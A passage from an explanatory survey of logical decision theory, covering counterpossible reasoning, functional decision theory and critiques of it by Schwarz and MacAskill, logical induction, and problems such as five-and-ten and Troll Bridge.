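The measure has other problems. Williamson doubts that counting sentences can work when both worlds contain infinitely many. *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* (Baras 2020) proves that the account has a counterintuitive result and finds that a suggested revision has a surprising implication. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025) argues that similarity causes trouble even for ordinary counterfactuals, for instance when outcomes depend on chance or the supposition is unspecific. It proposes using conditional chances instead, but those seem unlikely to help here, since a deterministic algorithm has no chance of returning anything but its actual output.

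On Berto and colleagues' impossible-worlds account, we also can't always swap two names for the same thing inside a counterpossible. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but they think we can suppose that Hesperus was not Phosphorus without supposing that Phosphorus was not itself. Williamson objects that a counterfactual concerns the planet and not our names for it, so the names can be swapped. LDT can't accept Berto and colleagues' view for algorithms and needs something like Williamson's principle. If "A" and "B" name the same algorithm, supposing that A returns "cooperate" has to mean supposing that B does too. Otherwise, the twin's act may stay the same when the agent supposes a change in its own. A similarity ordering could add this requirement, but the general theory doesn't include it.

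Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, try to preserve more logic by dividing impossible worlds into two kinds. Worlds of the first kind break metaphysical laws but still obey classical logic. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, for example, but we can suppose that it had 50 and reason classically about whether it would still be a metal. In the second kind, the anti-logical worlds, logic itself can fail, and sentences can have any truth values.

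A false statement about an algorithm's output causes a problem in both kinds of world. If it holds in the anti-logical worlds, the agent can't rely on anything following from it. If it holds in a world that obeys classical logic, the agent can reason normally about the payoffs, but at least one axiom of arithmetic must fail there, because the code and the axioms together imply that A returns "defect". Soares and Fallenstein had asked which laws of logic the supposition violates, and the question would now be which axioms of arithmetic fail. Huang and Wen establish which inferences are valid in their system by proving it sound, complete and decidable. The system also needs a function that selects the relevant worlds for each supposition, and the agent would still need a way to obtain that function.

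Berto and colleagues leave this to context. People in a conversation can tell from their shared interests which facts to hold fixed, but an agent deliberating alone needs a rule for choosing them. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek (2024) thinks that arguably no ordering works in every case, and suggests developing different ones for different applications. Artificial agents might learn which orderings earn them the most utility in typical scenarios. That could be useful in practice, but it relies on testing, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition because they did not trust tests to cover unfamiliar scenarios.

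The agent also has to assign probabilities to outcomes under an impossible supposition. If it supposes that a sentence and its negation are both true, it seems to have to give each a probability of 1, but the axioms of probability require the two to add up to 1. Williamson thinks it would be "in the worst methodological taste" to give up the axioms for the sake of counterpossibles. Kocurek distinguishes the agent's word "not", which may behave strangely under the supposition, from the ordinary "not" that theorists use to state the axioms. A sentence and the agent's negation of it can then both have probability 1 without violating the axioms. This seems to answer the formal objection, but it doesn't determine what the probabilities should be. Dai's mathematical intuition already satisfied a similar requirement, and it could still lead an agent to take both boxes.

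Kocurek prefers an approach without impossible worlds. To suppose something impossible, we interpret the words differently, so that the sentence is true. Someone who supposes that a rival logic is correct, for example, can interpret "not" as its supporters do. An agent supposing that "A" returns "cooperate" could interpret "A" as an algorithm that does, and if its twin also runs "A", the twin cooperates too. But the agent could also make the sentence true by interpreting "cooperate" to mean defect, and then nothing about the game would change. Kocurek says that only reasonable interpretations count and that context determines which ones are reasonable, and accepts that in this sense the problem "lingers".

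He also argues that most people don't face the problem. We don't know exactly which algorithm we use, so when we suppose that our algorithm returned "one box", we can imagine having a different algorithm. This is an ordinary possibility, and Kocurek, citing a similar idea in Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), thinks it is arguably enough to support one-boxing. The supposition becomes impossible only if we are certain which algorithm we have and would still be certain under the supposition. An agent that can read its own source code may be in that position. It then has to consult impossible worlds even though there are possible ones where it runs other code, which breaks Nolan's rule that possible worlds always come before impossible ones.

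## Logical decision theory as a family and functional decision theory (2015–2019)

TDT, UDT and the proof-based agents share one idea, and Yudkowsky grouped them under the name "logical decision theory" in a set of introductions on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, with separate versions for economists, computer scientists, analytic philosophers and "everyone else". The surviving copies show when the pages last changed but not when they first appeared. Yudkowsky last edited *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* on 31 October 2018, and the version for philosophers changed as late as August 2022. The main page, *Logical decision theories*, mentions the 2017 paper on FDT, so its present text is later than that paper.

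A theory belongs to the family if its followers decide as though they determined the logical output of their own algorithm. Yudkowsky wrote that no member was clearly ahead of the others. He gave a general formula, which he called functional decision theory:

Q(s) = (argmax_π Σ U(o) × P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o))(s)

Q is the whole calculation the agent is running, s is what she observes, and π is a policy. The corner brackets mark the statement that Q returns π. The triangle means supposing that this statement is a logical fact, so the last term is the probability of outcome o under that supposition. As in UDT1.1, the agent finds the best policy and then looks up what that policy prescribes for s.

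Yudkowsky knew two ways to calculate the triangle, TDT's surgery and proof search, and considered neither general. Proof search sometimes gives the wrong answer, and TDT's graphs might not handle anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places.

Arbital's introduction for economists applies the idea to voting. Suppose that a million people vote and the result is worth a billion dollars. Under CDT, if the winning margin is three votes, no single vote made a difference unless it caused someone else to vote. If the margin is one vote, half a million winners can each claim to have produced the whole billion. A logical decision theorist instead counts together the people who voted the same way for the same reason. Suppose there were 50,000 of them and the margin was 3 percent, or 30,000 votes. If their shared reasoning had led them to stay at home, the other side would have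 won, so together they produced the billion, or $20,000 each. Arbital's *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* compares the voter to a pocket calculator on Mars. It would be a mistake to imagine that calculator answering 5 while every other calculator still answered 4.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 50,000. Voters are not copies of one another, and each has to estimate how many people reason as she does.

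### Surgery on a function's output

In October 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares presented FDT to academic philosophers. They used the term "subjunctive dependence" for the way a prediction depends on the decision it predicts. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays, her notes depend on it both causally and subjunctively. But if humans and aliens had built calculators on opposite sides of the universe, both displays would depend on the same sum without either affecting the other. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

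Where a follower of CDT imagines changing her act and its effects, a follower of FDT imagines changing the output of her decision function and whatever subjunctively depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares write the two rules like this:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, x is what she has observed, and E(V | …) is the expected utility. G is a causal graph in the first rule, but in the second it must also show how logical facts affect everything else. The underlining means that FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) names a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever this calculation will return. She can use the variable without knowing its value, just as she can reason about 6288 + 1048 before computing the sum.

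For Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares give an FDT agent called Fiona a graph with these arrows:

- from FDT(P̲, G̲) to her act and to the prediction
- from the prediction to the contents of box B
- from her act and the contents of box B to her payoff

If Fiona sets FDT(P̲, G̲) to "one box", box B has a 99 percent chance of being full. If she sets it to "two boxes", the chance is 1 percent. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT, so she takes one box. Unlike a follower of EDT, she can compare the two acts even if she is certain which one she will perform, because surgery works even on an act she gives probability zero.

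Fiona should not switch to two-boxing at the last moment. She knows that she one-boxes, so she is 99 percent sure that the box is full, and she could also take another $1,000. But to work out what two-boxing would bring, she has to imagine her function returning "two boxes", in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty.

Fiona's graph is easy to draw because the story describes the predictor. For other cases, Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that would show what the world would be like if any given logical sentence were true, but they didn't know how to define one, so they made the graph an input to the theory. They called "the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning" FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They thought perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT was how to learn such graphs from observation.

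They nevertheless considered the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They argued that mathematicians reason comfortably about the twin prime conjecture being false, much as they once did about Fermat's Last Theorem, the example Yudkowsky had used to defend TDT. They added that an FDT agent needs only a narrow range of impossible suppositions, mostly about how other people's predictions of her would change, and that humans already handle these fairly well. As with TDT, the comparison with mathematicians fails for an agent who has already worked out her own output.

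### What FDT takes from TDT and UDT

FDT combines TDT's surgery with UDT's treatment of observations:

| | TDT | UDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent varies | The node for the result of her present computation | Her program's output, or in UDT1.1 her whole policy, without surgery | The node for her decision function's output on a given input |
| Whether she updates on observations | Yes | No | No, but they determine which node she varies |
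| Where the counterfactual comes from | A causal graph with added logical nodes | An unspecified "mathematical intuition", or a search for proofs | A graph of causal and logical dependence, given as an input |

Unlike the rule for CDT, the rule for FDT doesn't condition on Obs = x. If Fiona observes y instead of x, she keeps the same probabilities and intervenes on FDT(P̲, G̲, y̲) instead of FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲). Under the rule as written, she chooses one output for one input, as in Dai's original theory. Yudkowsky and Soares preferred a version in which she chooses a whole policy, as in the formula on Arbital, but the difference didn't affect their examples.

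This treatment of observations leads to FDT's most disputed advice. In Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Fiona can see the million in box B. The predictor put it there if and only if she expected Fiona to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes. Fiona takes only box B, because if her function returned "two boxes" on this input, box B would probably have been empty.

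Yudkowsky and Soares argue that her choice is equivalent to paying Parfit's driver after he has brought you to town, which many people think is rational. They add that followers of CDT and EDT would commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice, and that a follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the money. Their main argument is that FDT's followers nearly always find the box full, while followers of the other two theories nearly always find it empty.

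*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares, made the case with less familiar examples. It appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 2020, after drafts had circulated. In one example, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor then writes to her, explaining that he sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. A follower of EDT pays, because paying would be strong evidence that the house has no termites. Under FDT, the homeowner's decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. If t is the probability of termites, refusing is worth −1,000,000t dollars and paying is worth $1,000 less, so she refuses.

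A follower of CDT also refuses, but she does badly in another of Levinstein and Soares's cases, taken from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting there. You value your life at $1,000. For $1 you can buy a coin whose toss he cannot predict, and use it to choose the city. Under CDT, you treat his location as fixed, so at least one city is worth $500 or more to you. Buying the coin is worth only $499, so you don't buy it, and you die. Under FDT, either city you choose yourself is worth nothing, because Death would be there, so you buy the coin and have an even chance of surviving. Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might also recommend the coin. The case is still a better argument for FDT than Newcomb's problem, because few people would defend refusing to buy the coin.

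### Which algorithm a person runs

In the formula for FDT, the agent intervenes on the output of FDT itself. This suits a program that runs FDT and knows that it does, but people's decisions also depend on habits, nerves and moods. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a parasite that makes its hosts fonder of cats. An FDT agent would know her own formula, so she would have taken any evidence of infection into account before deciding whether to pet a cat. He remarks that FDT does not always describe people's behavior well.

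Levinstein and Soares encountered the same problem in a case from the philosopher James Joyce. You can shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes their hands shake, so that they always miss. Shooting is worth 10 if you don't have the lesion and −30 if you do, while not shooting is worth 0. The obvious graph for FDT, with an arrow from the lesion to the output of the decision function, is a problem because FDT(P̲, G̲) is a fixed function. The lesion can't change its output, just as the gene couldn't in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum story.

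The lesion must therefore affect the act by some other route, which the story doesn't describe. Levinstein and Soares suggest that everyone has a built-in tendency either to shoot or to hold fire, and that the lesion affects which one a person has. This tendency takes over with probability y, and otherwise the person does whatever FDT recommends. When FDT is in control, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that other ways of filling in the story could give other answers. A person who wants to follow FDT therefore needs to know which parts of her behaviour come from her reasoning, which can be hard to say even in an invented example like this one.

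### Schwarz and the contingent supposition

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In 2018 he published his objections. He asked why the agent should suppose something mathematically false when she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". That supposition describes an ordinary possibility, like the one Kocurek later appealed to. In making it, the agent might be supposing that she doesn't follow FDT, but Schwarz didn't see why that would matter.

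Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor is predicting her actual function. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine every predictor of her actual function expecting it to behave like the different one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

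This reply seems weak for Newcomb's problem. The predictor examined the agent, so if the agent had been a one-boxer, the predictor would have examined a one-boxer, and nothing impossible is involved. The reply works better for the twin dilemma, because if I were a different kind of agent, my twin might still be the kind she is now. To get the intended answer, I have to hold fixed that we are alike and let her character change with mine. Schwarz's supposition avoids the contradiction, but the agent still needs to know what to hold fixed.

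He also worried about supposing that FDT in general has a different output, because this changes what everyone who has ever followed it chose. Suppose you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were not to have children, you would probably never have existed, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT you should have children, and in this case its followers have much worse lives than followers of CDT.

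Schwarz also thought FDT's advice in the standard cases was "insane". In one case, you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you would never be in such a situation again. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replied that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option. Likewise, he argued, someone who can see whether the transparent box holds a million dollars or is empty does better by taking both boxes in either case. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

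He thought that whether FDT's followers do better depends on how one measures success. Among people already being blackmailed, followers of CDT lose less. Over a lifetime, followers of FDT may do better because they face fewer blackmailers. But an engineer who wanted a successful agent could get much the same benefit by building a CDT agent with different preferences, such as one proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in.

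In January 2019, a commenter on Schwarz's post argued that most of the situations where FDT does worse can't arise if predictors are perfect, and are improbable if they are only good. In the case about children, the commenter said, an endless line of ancestors must each have made the same miserable choice, but there must have been a first ancestor, who had no such reason to make it. Schwarz answered that he had always meant fallible predictors. He agreed that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he preferred to compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He conceded that he couldn't prove his test was better.

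The discussion resumed in May 2020, when another commenter relayed a LessWrong argument that someone who seems to face a blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of herself, whose choice determines whether the blackmail happens. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He still thought that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to what one should do in it, and he had found no argument against this. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from average success assumes that how the situation came about is relevant.

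### MacAskill's bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), raises the same question in a more extreme form. In his example, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. If she had expected you to take the left-hand box, she would have kept it empty. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.

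According to MacAskill, FDT requires you to take the bomb. This violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome.

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had commented on a draft, accepted the advice. He thought you should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. A policy of going left saves $100 almost every time and kills you once in 10^24 times, so it has the higher expected value unless you value your life at more than $10^26. Demski compared complaining about the bomb to calling a bet at excellent odds irrational because you lost. Other commenters pointed out that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids paying Parfit's driver once you are safely in town.

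Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill hadn't said what the simulation saw. If the simulated person saw no bomb, anyone who does see one knows the predictor has made a mistake, and an updateless agent would go right. If the simulated person did see a bomb, someone who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A selfish person would still go right, because the choice can hurt her only if she is real. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, since its utility function covers whole histories of the world and doesn't mark which person in them is "me". The commenter considered this a problem for applying UDT to humans, though not for designing an AI.

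MacAskill proposed using CDT to evaluate acts and characters separately. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because other people respond to her character. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares had confused the two by drawing conclusions about which acts are right from how well different kinds of agents do. Demski answered that the best character ought to lead to the best acts. He argued that followers of CDT and EDT would often choose to be FDT agents in future problems, while an FDT agent would choose to stay as it is. MacAskill had said in his post that he was unlikely to join the discussion.

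### Predictors that don't simulate anyone

A predictor can do better than chance without running anything like your algorithm. In MacAskill's example, Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and the predictor goes by nationality. FDT seems to treat this correlation as merely statistical and to recommend two-boxing. Since most real predictions are more like this than like a simulation, MacAskill concluded that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it.

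Most of the commenters who discussed the example were willing to two-box there, since one-boxing can't make anyone Scottish. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes the same view of a predictor who looks only at eye colour. But it also describes a version of Death who knows nothing about how you think and looks up your location in a reliable appointment book. Levinstein and Soares count this as subjunctive dependence, since the book lists "Damascus" only because your decision procedure returns "stay". Subjunctive dependence therefore doesn't require the predictor to run the algorithm. MacAskill replied to those who would two-box that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

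If FDT treats predictors and mere correlations differently, there must be a boundary between them. MacAskill imagines a physical process that causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the box. An agent following FDT would take both boxes. If the process instead affected the money only through someone who examined the process and worked out what the agent would do, the agent would presumably take one box. Between these cases are observers who barely understand what they are doing, and at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

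Demski replied that every theory of expected utility has such thresholds. Another commenter gave the example of choosing the cheaper of two hotels, where a tiny change in price can reverse the decision. But the hotels are almost equally good when the choice switches, whereas if subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the advantage of one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 when the predictor crosses the boundary.

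The reply works if you can be uncertain whether the prediction depends on your decision function. Let r be the probability that it does, and suppose that the prediction is then 99 percent accurate. The advantage of one-boxing is 979,000r − 1,000(1 − r) dollars, which rises smoothly with r and passes zero when r is 1 in 980. Switching at that point is then as ordinary as changing hotels. But this requires either a fact about dependence, whose probability is r, or a measure of how similar two algorithms are, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledged that they had no full theory of similarity.

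### Two calculators that disagree about a minus sign

MacAskill denied that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He compared an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the result and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If a minus sign abroad means that the number is positive, they run the same one. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is correct. He argued that whether a predictor's simulation runs your algorithm likewise depends on how someone chooses to interpret its outputs, so FDT's advice does too.

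He added that most theories of computation allow a physical process to run a great many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might happen to match your decision function under some interpretation. If you then suppose that the function had a different output, you also have to suppose that the economy is different, not just the prediction, and this could make one-boxing look good or bad for irrelevant reasons.

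One commenter thought the calculators posed no difficulty because their outputs match under a simple translation. If a simulation of you thinks in French, you can match "one box" with *une boîte* and "two boxes" with *deux boîtes*, and ignore differences in weight or speed that don't affect the payoff. This argument seems right for a simulation built to predict you, since the predictor uses one of the interpretations when she fills the box. But it doesn't deal with the economy, which also matches under some translation and does affect the payoff.

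Demski agreed that a satisfactory account would have to exclude cases like the economy, and that FDT didn't yet have one. He pointed out that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation also needs facts about which computations a brain performs. He also suggested that logical counterfactuals might be partly subjective, like the probabilities a person starts with. On that view, two people could draw different graphs of the same situation without either being mistaken. Someone who already has a graph could use FDT, but no one could hope to show that one-boxing is correct for everyone.

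MacAskill concluded that FDT is less a new theory than a "promissory note" until someone explains its counterfactuals. Demski conceded that the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he didn't believe any could. He argued that physics is mathematics, so a causal decision theorist who imagines a different act is also imagining a mathematical falsehood. A commenter objected that one can describe a physical system mathematically, change its state at a given moment, and calculate what happens next without contradiction. The reply in the thread was that the argument no longer held up as stated and that "physics is math" was not enough to support it.

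## Estimating the effect of a choice under logical uncertainty (2016–2019)

FDT needs a graph of logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares had no general way to draw one. An agent that is still unsure of its own output might not need a graph. It could assign a probability to each possible output, condition on each in turn, and return the one with the best expected payoff. This would apply EDT's rule to the result of a computation. The agent would still need a way to assign the probabilities, and MIRI researchers proposed one in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016).

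### A market in mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, and no claim can be less probable than another claim that implies it. So a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not she has calculated it.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. Prices can change every day. A slow "deductive process" adds theorems to a public list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters. Traders look at the prices so far and decide what to buy and sell.

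Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, she might lose everything she has spent. After that, each share is worth $1, and her profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. To define exploitation in general, we calculate a trader's net worth on each day under every assignment of truth values that fits the theorems listed so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". She exploits the market if these figures, across all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

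A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if computing its trades for day n takes time polynomial in n.

Traders can profit even from sentences that nobody ever proves. If PA proves "X or Y" but proves neither X nor Y, a trader might buy ten shares in X at 20 cents each and ten in Y at 30 cents each. She pays $5 for shares that must together be worth at least $10. Prices that allowed this every day would be exploitable, so a logical inductor's prices have to reflect the connection between X and Y.

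Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and gave an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single trader, and each day finds prices at which that trader would make almost no profitable trades. Such prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to vary continuously with prices, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

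The long-run guarantees are strong. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give them probabilities close to 1, often long before anyone could prove them. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to give a probability of about 10 percent to each one being a 7. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, which matters for an agent whose choices depend on them. But Garrabrant and colleagues had poor bounds on how long any of this takes, called the algorithm impractical, and noted that it does not make decisions.

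### The price of an untaken action

The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor became known as logical inductor decision theory. An agent faces a sequence of problems, one a day. On day n, it returns

argmax_a E_n(U_n | A_n = a)

A_n is the agent's output, U_n is its payoff, and E_n is the expectation according to that day's prices. As long as the agent hasn't ruled out an output, it can condition on that output without dividing by zero.

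Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this agent can still fail the five-and-ten problem. The agent takes either 5 or 10, for a utility of 0.5 or 1 respectively. It takes 5 only if its expected utility conditional on taking 5 is higher than its expected utility conditional on taking 10.

Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that leads the agent to settle on 5. One trader starts with most of the market's money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition turns out to be false. These bets hold the expected utility of taking 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking 10 at about 0, so the agent takes 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about taking 5 were accurate and its bets about taking 10 are void. It can do the same the next day, and no other trader has enough money to move the prices.

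These prices satisfy the logical induction criterion. The trader would lose money on the false belief about taking 10 only if the agent took 10, and the belief prevents the agent from doing so. The problem can also arise when the probability of an action is small but not zero. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that a conditional probability is a ratio, so an error in the numerator grows when we divide by a small number. If the agent gives an action a probability of 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the probability of "the agent takes this action and gets the money" changes the conditional probability by 50 percentage points.

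A commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out that proof-based agents with an oracle can solve the problem without playing chicken. Sam Eisenstat, who worked on these problems with the MIRI researchers, agreed that provability could fix this example. The inductor would have to give probability 1 to whatever the deductive process had already proved, and obey propositional logic exactly. But Garrabrant meant the example to represent harder problems, where the agent can't prove what an action would yield and has to generalize from experience.

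Another commenter suggested giving money to traders who would bet on every action, so that all the actions looked possible at the start of each decision. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't make the misleading trader lose anything, because her bets on taking 10 remain void unless the agent sometimes takes 10.

### Random exploration

Garrabrant considered forcing the agent to do that. The modified agent has a small threshold, ε:

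1. If the probability of taking 5 is below ε, take 5.
2. If the probability of taking 10 is below ε, take 10.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation.

This is the chicken rule with "nearly certain" in place of "proved". The agent can't predict when it will explore, because it explores only when it is too confident that it won't. The trader who bet against taking 10 now loses money whenever the agent explores, and the agent learns to take 10 on at least a fraction 1 − ε of days.

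An agent that makes many decisions might do something disastrous this way. Garrabrant thought the larger problem was that taking an action to explore can have different effects from taking it deliberately. In his example, the agent keeps the 5 or 10 it takes and also gets a bonus of up to 100, which rises with the probability its own logical inductor assigns to its taking 5. This resembles Newcomb's problem with a predictor who knows exactly as much as the agent. An agent that reliably took 5 would get nearly 105, while one that reliably took 10 would get only slightly more than 10.

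The agent learns to take 10. By the time it acts, the probability that determines the bonus is fixed, and the agent can look it up. Exploring doesn't change that probability, because the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore. So whenever the agent explores, it finds that taking 10 is worth 5 more than taking 5, which is the dominance argument for two-boxing.

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. If both start out cooperating, the opponent doesn't anticipate an exploratory defection, so the agent does better when it defects. The agent learns from exploration only that its own defections benefit it, so it learns to defect more often. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

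*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an everyday version. You apply for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If you stole once at random, it might go well, because she couldn't have predicted it and might not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. But she wouldn't hire you if you were someone who would steal routinely. Even an accurate estimate of what happens when you steal at random would therefore be a bad guide to whether you should be a thief.

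### A predictor with a different logical inductor

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even when the predictor can foresee exploration. He gives the agent and the predictor separate logical inductors. The predictor's inductor is much more powerful, but each day the agent sees a random bit that the predictor won't learn until much later. The predictor also knows exactly what the agent would do if it saw the other value.

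The agent again takes 5 or 10. If the bit is 1, it gets a bonus of up to 100, depending on how probable the predictor considers it that the agent would have taken 5 if the bit had been 0. With a perfect predictor and no exploration, the four possible policies have these payoffs:

| If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Payoff on 0 | Payoff on 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 | Take 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
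| Take 5 | Take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 10 | Take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 10 | Take 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

The agent learns the third policy. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so it takes 10. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done on 0, which it can no longer affect, so it takes 10 again. If the agent could commit to a policy before seeing the bit, it would choose the first.

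This is counterfactual mugging again, and Garrabrant thought such situations were common because they arise whenever someone wants to keep a secret. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob. Bob, who has an incentive to be honest, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows only her low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her cards, Bob always says 50 percent and she loses 25 cents each time. But when she holds a low card, showing it would save her 25 cents.

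UDT chooses a policy using its prior, but Garrabrant didn't know how to do this with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from updating a fixed prior that it could go back to. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent in the real world has to think of new possibilities. Its earlier self can't have chosen a policy for a situation it never imagined.

### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule itself leads to a bad argument. Demski (2019), in *Troll Bridge*, explains it with a story that he tentatively credits to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the version for proof-based agents, these are the payoffs:

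| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | 10 | −10 |
| The agent stays | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Since staying yields 0, we can simplify its rule to crossing if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and staying otherwise. This rule avoids the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem.

Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can reason as follows:

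1. Suppose that C is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its code, it must have found a proof that crossing yields 10.
3. So it is provable both that crossing yields −10 and that crossing yields 10. It is therefore provable that the agent does not cross.
4. But PA can verify the proof that crossing yields 10, and can see from the code that the agent crosses if there is such a proof. It is therefore provable that the agent does cross.
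5. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10. That is C. So if C is provable, C is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays. In his first presentation, Demski applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a commenter noted that this isn't valid in general. The proof here avoids this problem by first supposing that C is provable.

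Not crossing is understandable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed bothered Demski. The agent reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

Eisenstat had first described the problem without a bridge or a troll, in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. The conjecture, which came from a MIRI workshop, was roughly that if there is a short proof that A implies B, then B would be true if A were true. In Eisenstat's version, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 yields 5. PA proves that taking action 1 yields 0, and doesn't prove that it yields 10. According to the conjecture, PA would therefore have been inconsistent if the agent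 had taken action 1. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a different measure based on proof length, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

He located the mistake in the step from "the agent crosses" to "the agent found a proof". The proof search causes the action, so this step goes from an effect to its cause. The step is logically valid, but it isn't how we usually predict an action's consequences. TDT's surgery would cut the link between the action and the search, but proof-based agents had no equivalent.

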